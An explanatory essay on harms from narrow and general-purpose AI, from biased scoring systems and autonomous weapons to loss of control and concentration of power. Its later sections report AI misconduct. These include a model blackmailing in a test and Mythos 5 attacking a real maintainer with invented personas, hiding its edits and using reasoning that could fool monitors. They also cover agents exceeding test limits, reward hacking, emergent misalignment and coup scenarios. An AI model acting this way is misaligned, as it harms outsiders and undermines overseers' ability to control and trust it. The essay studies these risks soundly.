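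Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where its cars ran into trouble in November 2026. On November 5, three of them drove into a closed construction zone on US 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California barred driverless Waymos from its freeways on November 11, and the company stopped freeway rides across the country. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the state's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents. The ban is consistent with the crash figures, because a system can drive very well on ordinary streets and still be dangerous around roadworks.

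### Aiming at the wrong target

Developers train a system to predict something they can measure, which may not be what they care about. American hospitals use software to pick out patients with complex illnesses who would benefit from extra care. One widely used program predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower scores than their illnesses warranted.

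Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found this bias in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* by comparing the scores of 49,618 patients, 6,079 of them Black, with signs of how ill they were. At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

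The program predicted costs well, so a developer who checked only its accuracy would have found nothing wrong. Once the researchers knew where to look, though, the fault was fairly easy to reduce. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined costs with the number of chronic conditions a patient had. By one measure, this cut the bias by 86%, according to Chicago Booth. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) points out that auditors can break down a narrow system's errors by race or sex because its task and correct answers are settled in advance.

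### When conditions change

Waymo's trouble with roadworks is an example of a system meeting conditions its developers did not prepare it for. The cars rely partly on detailed maps made in advance. Road crews can move cones, put up barriers and start directing traffic by hand within an hour, and then the map is wrong. A human driver usually recognises roadworks even when the arrangement of cones is new to them.

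Developers can't always repair this kind of failure by adding a rule. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after similar incidents, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, and returned to freeways in July. Between October 1 and the new recall in November, 11 of its cars entered closed freeway lanes. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that three did so on November 9, three days after Waymo restricted where its cars could drive to avoid such closures. Federal investigators are also looking into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. Most of those violations happened after Waymo said it had sent out a fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

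A car in a closed lane is at least easy to notice. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers did test it, on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Sánchez explains that doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so none of them was in a position to see the overall pattern. (The test couldn't establish how much of the failure came from using the model in new surroundings and how much had been there all along.)

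### Feedback loops

Some systems influence the data that their developers later use to judge or retrain them. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police start with 60 patrols in one and 40 in the other. If each patrol records one crime a week, the records will show 60 crimes in the first district and 40 in the second. A program that allocates patrols according to recorded crime will recommend the same split each week, and the records will seem to confirm it. If the police send all their spare patrols to whichever district has the higher count, the gap will grow.

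In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a predictive-policing program on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. It would have directed police toward Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. This was a simulation, so it shows what the program would have recommended but not how officers would have responded.

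Such a loop could have formed in the welfare office of the Dutch city of Rotterdam. From 2017 the city used a program to give everyone on welfare a fraud-risk score, based partly on age, gender and command of Dutch. 1619 Education reports that the program was trained on data about people the city had already investigated. If investigators had looked harder at people who spoke poor Dutch, they would have found more fraud among them, and the program would have learned to give such people higher scores, sending investigators back to them. A city can weaken the loop by investigating some people at random and using the results to check the scores.

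### Deferring to the machine

Organisations often respond to worries about AI errors by promising that a person will make the final decision. This helps only if the person is willing and able to disagree with the AI. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms along with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

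Real screening software is wrong far less often than that, and the radiologists knew that no patient's health depended on their answers, but the drop is still too large to dismiss. Software can also mislead people by failing to flag a cancer. In a smaller study, ten British screeners caught 71% of a set of cancers alone, but only 39% when they used software that had failed to flag those cancers.

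Doctors also follow bad advice from human experts. In another experiment in the review, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. But a flawed program can give the same wrong answer in every hospital that buys it, so it can do harm on a larger scale than a bad adviser who misleads a few colleagues.

Doctors who get used to help from AI might lose some of their own skill. Polish researchers studied 19 experienced specialists before and after their clinics introduced software that spots growths in the bowel. When the specialists worked without the software, they found growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. Something else may have changed over those months, such as the mix of patients, so the drop is only a warning sign for now.

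### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

This sort of system did the most harm to the public where officials attached severe penalties to it. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. It stopped their childcare benefits and demanded that they repay everything they had ever received, sometimes over tiny mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Marriages broke up and people lost their homes. Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

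In 2013 the Dutch tax office introduced a program that scored benefit applications by how likely they were to contain errors. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), one of the program's risk factors was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. Equinet reports that official investigators also found that a self-learning program counted foreign nationality against people when selecting whom to investigate. Deleting nationality from the data might not have solved the problem. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that an apparently neutral fact, such as a postal code, can stand in for nationality or ethnicity.

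Authorities placed 2,090 children from affected families in care between 2015 and June 2022, according to Statistics Netherlands (NL Times, *Far more children taken from homes of victims*, 2022). Some of those placements might have happened anyway. But in 2025, ministers acknowledged that the care system had failed these children by not sufficiently recognising the cause of their families' problems (Government of the Netherlands, *Government acknowledges additional suffering of children placed in care*, 2025).

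The government first expected to compensate several thousand parents but ended up paying 44,000, at 30,000 euros or more each. NL Times put the expected cost of the whole operation at 11.7 billion euros. In June 2026, NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 had not been victims. Records showed that the tax office had written to many of them before stopping their payments, giving them a chance to respond. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the finance ministry did not explicitly deny NRC's report but said it couldn't give a number without going through every file again.

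The wrongful accusations began nine years before officials started using the algorithm, so it can't explain the whole scandal. Officials chose to treat small mistakes as fraud and to demand full repayment, and the algorithm helped them choose which families to target. A more accurate algorithm would have spared some of those families, but anyone it still flagged would have faced the same penalties.

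### Why a score can't be fair in every way

Even if a tax office removed every bad proxy and feedback loop from its fraud program, it would still have to choose between different kinds of fairness. This problem became famous in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. *Machine Bias* reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants. The program's maker replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

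Both could be right. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained why with an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

In the case of benefit fraud, the terms mean:

- p is the base rate, the share of a group who have committed fraud.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are guilty.
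- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of guilty people whom the program misses.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of innocent people whom the program flags.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 50% of one group and 30% of the other are guilty. The program treats the groups alike in two respects: in each, it misses 40% of the guilty, and 60% of the people it flags are guilty.

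| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people | 500 | 300 |
| Guilty people flagged (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| All people flagged (60% of them guilty) | 500 | 300 |
| Innocent people flagged | 200 | 120 |
| All innocent people | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 ≈ 17% |

An innocent person in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as an innocent person in group B. The tax office could bring group A's rate down to 17% by flagging fewer of its members. But if 60% of the flags must still be correct, the program will catch only about 129 of the 500 guilty people in group A. It will miss 74% of the fraud there, compared with 40% in group B, so group B can reasonably complain.

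For any useful program, the conflict goes away only if the two groups have the same base rate or the flags are never wrong. A human official doing the flagging would face the same conflict, so going back to human judgement would not resolve it. Someone has to decide which inequality is least bad, and the answer may depend on what happens to the people flagged. A high false-positive rate matters much less if a flag leads to a polite phone call than if it leads to a demand for 30,000 euros.

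The base rates may also be wrong. A tax office knows only how many people in each group it has caught committing fraud, not how many have committed it. If it has investigated group A more heavily, that may partly explain the apparent difference between 50% and 30%.

### Could a narrow system cause a catastrophe?

So far the harms have been serious but limited to particular hospitals, roads or benefit offices. Human control may not prevent much worse harm, because people may not have enough time to use it, and those in control may want to do harm. Many people still assume that narrow AI can't do anything much worse. The World Economic Forum's 2018 article *In order to prepare for the impact of AI*, for example, says that narrow AI may outperform people at some tasks, but "it remains under human control".

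On May 6, 2010, the US stock market went through what became known as the flash crash, which US market regulators reconstructed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. An investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The program matched its selling to 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and began trading them back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. This trading raised the volume, so the original program sold even faster.

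The price of the contracts fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading in them for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for a few more minutes, and some briefly traded for a penny, but most prices had recovered within about a quarter of an hour of the pause. People still disagree about how much the selling program was to blame. Navinder Sarao, a London trader, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with fake orders, which prosecutors said had contributed to the crash.

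None of these programs needed to understand anything beyond buying and selling. But their narrowness helped end the crash. A program that can only place orders can't get around a five-second trading pause, because it can't open an account elsewhere or persuade an engineer to switch the safeguard off.

### Nuclear warning systems

A false alarm about a nuclear attack could do irreversible damage. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. Three years earlier, a faulty 46-cent chip had filled American warning displays with nonexistent missiles.

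Neither system was AI in the modern sense, but each did one narrow job. Better software would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but it can't change the fact that real attacks are extremely rare. A system might catch every attack and give a false alarm on only one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on any given day were one in a million, that system would still give about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. Developers also have no recordings of real nuclear attacks to train or test such a system on. A better record might even make the system more dangerous in one respect, because Petrov's successors would have less reason to doubt it.

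In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rules out connecting a warning program directly to the missiles, but it does much less to reduce the risk that a leader with ten minutes to decide will believe whatever the program reports.

### Choosing targets

Armies have already connected narrow AI systems to weapons. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human involvement, and it doesn't need to be sophisticated. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, flies over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. The American Patriot air-defence system can fire automatically, or recommend a target and leave the decision to its crew. In March 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, accepted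 the classification and fired, killing both men in the jet.

Software can also increase the number of people an army attacks. In *Lavender* (2024), published in +972 Magazine, Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli military had used a program of that name to score how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. According to the intelligence officers he interviewed, it marked as many as 37,000 people. They said the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases, which would mean about 3,700 mistakes, and that officers sometimes approved a strike after only 20 seconds on a target. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were merely tools to help analysts.

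Stuart Russell has argued that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. Killing a million people with rifles takes a great many soldiers, any of whom may refuse, whereas someone with enough small armed drones would need hardly any help. The drones would have to fly, avoid obstacles and recognise human beings, which are all narrow abilities. Gubrud had also argued in 1997 that human reluctance slows down wars, but he thought that removing this limit would take a general replacement for the brain. If Russell is right, narrow AI could remove it. However, an attacker would still have to build, store and transport the drones unnoticed, and defenders can jam them or shoot them down.

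### Biological design tools

Biological design tools, such as AlphaFold, are narrow models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, proteins or genomes. Scientists use them to develop medicines and vaccines, but the worry is that someone could use similar tools to make a toxin or a virus more harmful. The tool would still be working correctly and under human control.

The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, assessed 57 leading tools and put 13 in the group of greatest concern. Eight of those 13 were fully open, so anyone could download them and their developers couldn't withdraw the copies. Most such tools also need much less computing power to train than a chatbot, so laws that apply only above a high computing threshold don't cover them.

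Assessments of what the tools can do go out of date quickly. In March 2025, the US National Academies concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that existing tools could help to design toxins but could not design a new virus. The conclusion about viruses no longer held six months later, when scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that they had used AI to design complete virus genomes. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria, are far simpler than those that cause pandemics, and could eventually help to treat infections. The scientists had also left viruses that infect people out of the training data.

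The main reply to these fears is that somebody still has to turn a design into a working organism, which takes equipment, materials and practical skill that people mostly learn by working alongside others in a laboratory. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and several trained scientists in the 1990s, but its attempts at biological weapons failed, though it later killed people with nerve gas. The cult lacked the practical skill to make biological weapons, and a better design would not have supplied it.

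This reply is strong for amateurs but much weaker for a government weapons programme or a skilled biologist with a laboratory, because they already have what Aum lacked and a better design might be what they need. Controls on materials are also imperfect. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous requests, but in 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that this software had missed many AI-redesigned versions of known dangerous proteins. After the companies updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

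### Does generality matter less than the domain?

These cases suggest that the danger of a system depends more on its domain and what people connect it to than on how general it is. A spam filter and a tool for designing viruses may be equally narrow, but only the virus tool could contribute to a pandemic. The same face recognition program that sorts holiday photographs could be lethal on an armed drone.

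How bad the harm from a narrow system could be depends on its domain and what it is connected to. These two factors are useful for comparing narrow systems with each other, but less useful for comparing them with general ones. Both are harder to know in advance for a general-purpose model, because it covers many domains and its users decide later what to connect it to. People using a narrow tool also have to carry out the rest of a plan themselves. A virus-design tool can't order supplies or advise a beginner on what went wrong in the laboratory, whereas a general-purpose model could at least try.

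### Maven: narrow product, general model

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is narrow or general. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage, which is a narrow task. By 2026 Maven had become a much larger system, supplied by the software company Palantir, for finding and choosing targets. It reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28. Maven helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

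One strike in the war hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Nobody has publicly established whether an AI system chose the school.

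Maven is a targeting system with one purpose, one kind of customer and a specialised screen, so a buyer could easily take it for narrow AI. Relins and Birks, writing about similar products for the police, warn that tailored packaging can make a tool look purpose-built when it runs on a general-purpose model. They argue that such a tool still has the model's weaknesses, including open-ended answers that are hard to check and fluent explanations that may not reflect how it reached those answers. An army that tested Maven only on whether it could recognise a truck would learn very little about these weaknesses.

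## What dangers come with generality and autonomy?

A police force can test face-matching software before using it by running it on a few thousand pairs of photographs, counting the wrong matches and comparing the error rates for different groups of people. If the force buys a general-purpose model to summarise witness statements, it will find it much harder to decide which errors to count, because a summary can get every fact right and still mislead by leaving out the sentence that clears the suspect.

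Relins and Birks argue that this difference undermines all four requirements usually set for public-sector AI: accuracy, fairness, explanation and accountability. Without a fixed task, even automatic checks can mislead. They cite Rein, who in 2025 gave models automatically marked programming tasks and found that code that passed was often still unfit for use.

Bias in written summaries might mean calling one ethnic group's behaviour "aggressive" and another's "distressed", and someone would have to read many summaries to notice. Standard bias tests may miss it too. Relins and Birks cite Bai and colleagues (2025), who found that models that passed such tests still linked race with crime and weapons when tested indirectly, and that these links affected the models' decisions.

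An analyst can find out what drives a risk score by changing one input at a time. A chatbot will give a reason for its answer when asked, but the reason may be wrong. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A for the next question, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

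The remaining safeguard is the person who checks the output. An officer who reads a risk score can add knowledge that the program lacks. But to check a summary properly, the officer has to read the statements, which is the work the force bought the model to avoid. Relins and Birks conclude that it is incoherent to expect both the full time savings and real oversight. This goes a bit too far, because an officer can check a summary's claims in minutes if each one links to a line in a statement, though finding an omission would still mean reading everything. The force could also restrict the model to one job, such as pulling out dates, and test it on that. But it couldn't test every use its officers find, because they can try a new one just by writing a prompt.

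In these examples, a person at least sees the output before anything happens. An AI agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself, may send an email or delete a file before anyone checks what it is doing.

### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by experts led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use means deliberate harm, such as fraud or cyberattacks. Malfunctions range from invented facts to systems that escape human control. Systemic risks come from how society as a whole uses AI, and they can arise even if every system works as its developer intended. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) lists job losses, concentration of power and the erosion of people's autonomy as systemic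 risks.

The harms of narrow AI fit the same scheme, but a narrow system usually causes only one kind of harm. A single general-purpose model could help a fraudster, give a doctor the wrong dose for a patient and put translators out of work.

Bengio's group also describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait for good evidence may suffer harm they could have prevented. The dilemma is worst for loss of control, because the most convincing evidence would be a disaster.

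### The argument for loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. The usual argument that it could happen has four steps:

1. A system can be extremely capable and still have almost any goal.
2. Most goals are easier to achieve with more power and resources, and harder to achieve after being switched off.
3. Training gives systems the goals their developers want only imperfectly.
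4. Oversight gets harder as systems become more capable.

If all four are true, developers could build a system that has the wrong goal, a reason to resist correction and the ability to do so, even if the system isn't conscious and doesn't hate anyone.

Bostrom named the first step the orthogonality thesis. For example, if a programmer reverses the sign of the score that a chess program gives each position, the same search will work just as skilfully towards losing. The case is less clear for language models, which learn facts and values from the same human writing, so a better understanding of people might come with better values. Betley and colleagues tested something close to this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Afterwards, it gave malicious answers to a set of selected, unrelated questions about 20% of the time, sometimes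 recommending that AI enslave humanity. It was still a capable model, although a little training had greatly changed its apparent values.

The second step is mostly theory. Stuart Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it's switched off. Suppose a system can bring about any of four outcomes, one of which is being switched off, while the other three require it to keep running. If its goal ranks the four at random, one of those three will rank first 75% of the time. If 999 of 1,000 outcomes require it to keep running, the figure is 99.9%. Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

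Their theorem applies to agents that pursue their goals perfectly, and its result is a count over all the goals an agent might have. But developers don't choose goals at random, and they can train a model to accept being switched off. So the theorem gives us a reason to expect trouble if training goes wrong, but we can't use it to estimate how often training will go wrong.

There is much more evidence for the third step. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, which boats earn by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players. The hospital software that predicted costs when its buyers cared about illness had the same fault. Newer models still have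 this fault. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking ability.

The evidence on the fourth step is mixed. People can't read code as fast as models write it, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than afterwards. Developers can use AI models to watch other models and can read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but nobody knows whether these methods will keep working as models become more capable.

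The conclusion remains an inference, since no AI system is known to have permanently escaped human control, but there are some signs of how near an escape might be. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs without people knowing (*Progress Report*, 2026). However, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for sabotage of safety research by four leading models and confirmed no cases (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026).

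### An attack on a real programmer

For some years, the best-known evidence about agents with bad intentions came from tests that researchers had designed to provoke them. In May 2025, Anthropic gave models access to emails showing that a fictional man was planning to shut the AI down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes the lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, explaining how the team kept closing off the model's other options. AISI had criticised many tests of this kind for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions.

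During a test at AISI itself in July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions that nobody was trying to provoke. AISI had given seven models a hacking exercise in which they had to find protected data on a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

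In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In another of the 19 actions, an agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

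The set-up encouraged some of this behaviour. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs faulty instructions led them to believe they couldn't complete the exercise without going outside its limits. But agents also went outside the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed. None of them broke out of AISI's isolated test environment; AISI had deliberately given them internet access.

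Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so perhaps it thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the attack. An agent on a long task periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked it whether attacking would harm a real person.

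After about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but even after 16 it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An instruction like that would normally come from the user, not the agent's own notes, so this doesn't show that Mythos 5 would ignore a user 12% of the time. Anthropic ran its own replays from a particular point in the incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

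Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments for its actions. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was finishing the task. If so, the incident would be another example of imperfect training, and explaining it wouldn't require a desire for power. They admit that their evidence for the cause is indirect, because they don't know exactly how Anthropic trained the model.

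The team then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 in 8%. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never did. Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the apparent improvement comes from better values and how much from better recognition of tests. Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet.

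Motivated reasoning could also defeat monitors that read an agent's reasoning, because they may accept the same bad arguments. Anthropic judged that one of its monitors would probably have missed a separate incident involving Mythos 5 for this reason. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the AISI attack immediately.

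Such incidents still seem rare. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, then a fourth in records the scan had missed. At least one well-known case happened outside a test. Anthropic (2026) describes how a volunteer for matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected an agent's contribution. The agent then published an article attacking him to make him change his mind.

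### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Järviniemi's team published its findings about three months after the incident, and by then Anthropic had newer models. If AI progress speeds up, developers and evaluators will have even less time to understand one model before the next arrives. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help.

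METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but with much uncertainty. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant.

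In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, but even if the figure were right, a company's progress could speed up far less. Suppose that half the time needed to build a better model is spent on people's work and the other half on waiting for computers to finish experiments. If people work 12 times faster, the total time falls to about 54% of what it was (0.5/12 + 0.5), so progress is 1.85 times as fast. Even infinitely fast workers could at most double the speed of progress, unless they also found ways to learn as much from fewer or shorter experiments.

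The estimate has other weaknesses: it relies on tasks that are easy to mark, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

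Some of the measured acceleration comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. Infobae reports that the speed-up on Anthropic's own index of test scores was 1.9 times with those models included, compared with 1.7 times in an earlier Anthropic figure that left them out. METR studied only Anthropic, so its result can't show whether other companies are speeding up too.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's result puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That requires the acceleration itself to keep growing. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk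 Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, while finding it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the best-known alternative to this way of thinking in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in charge. Factories took a long time to benefit from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the benefits of AI to come slowly for the same reason, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

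They also distinguish a system's capability from its power. A highly capable model can do little harm if nobody gives it access to anything important. Businesses have reasons to try an agent in minor roles first, and one that behaves badly there is unlikely to be given control of a power station. They don't think safety should depend on giving models the right values. Engineers already know how to limit a program's permissions, record its actions and install automatic cut-offs, like the five-second pause that helped end the 2010 flash crash.

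The AISI incident supports part of this argument. Mythos 5's values didn't keep it from attempting the attack, but the maintainer's ordinary caution about strange code stopped it. The small failure also led AISI to tighten its controls before a large one occurred, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

However, AISI left internet access open even though it specialises in dangerous AI. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Good behaviour in minor roles may not predict how the next model will behave if it is much more capable or can tell when it is being tested. People also don't always wait for their institution's approval before using AI. Scott Alexander and colleagues replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that many professionals already use chatbots in serious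 work, and Relins and Birks also observe that much of the uptake in public services comes from individual staff.

AI's slow spread through the economy also does little to slow its use inside AI companies. Anthropic's researchers can use its newest model without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise. So Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case against the idea that a clever chatbot would soon take over the world's businesses, but a weaker one about the companies that build the most capable systems and use them first.

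### Power in a few hands

Even if every AI system were perfectly obedient, it would matter a great deal whom the systems obeyed. Armed drones could replace some of the soldiers who might refuse to help a general seize power. The general would still need officials to collect taxes and engineers to run the electric grid, but AI that can do nearly all cognitive work could replace many of them too.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group take over a country. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person instead of to the law. An insider at an AI company could secretly train models to serve the insider's interests, even after a government or army had bought them. Or a few people could have sole use of systems that are much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

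There is no example of such a coup, and the systems it would require may not exist yet. A would-be dictator would still need control of physical force, and rivals would have AI too. Faster AI research could make rivals less of a check. If one developer starts level with its rivals but moves twice as fast, after a year they will need another year to reach the same point. Outsiders may not find out, because the most capable models can stay inside a company for months before release. Secrecy has a legitimate purpose, since publishing the methods would help everyone go faster, but it also hides the size of the lead.

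Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about concentration of power, which is one reason they oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies. They would instead let it spread and make society better at withstanding misuse. Wider access would make it harder for one group to dominate, but it would also make dangerous capabilities easier to obtain. The better choice depends partly on which kind of misuse defenders can stop.

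### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to spread ideas. If AI systems can fill these roles more cheaply, the institutions will have less reason to look after people.

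Each decision to hand work to AI could be sensible on its own. A company that replaces its managers with AI may be able to undercut one that doesn't. A government that lets AI draft its laws and assess its citizens may work faster than its rivals. These changes could reinforce one another. Companies that no longer depend on workers could lobby for laws that suit them, and citizens who rely on AI for news and advice could find it harder to understand what is happening or to organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody intended it. Keeping each system obedient to its owner wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because competition would still push owners to replace people with AI.

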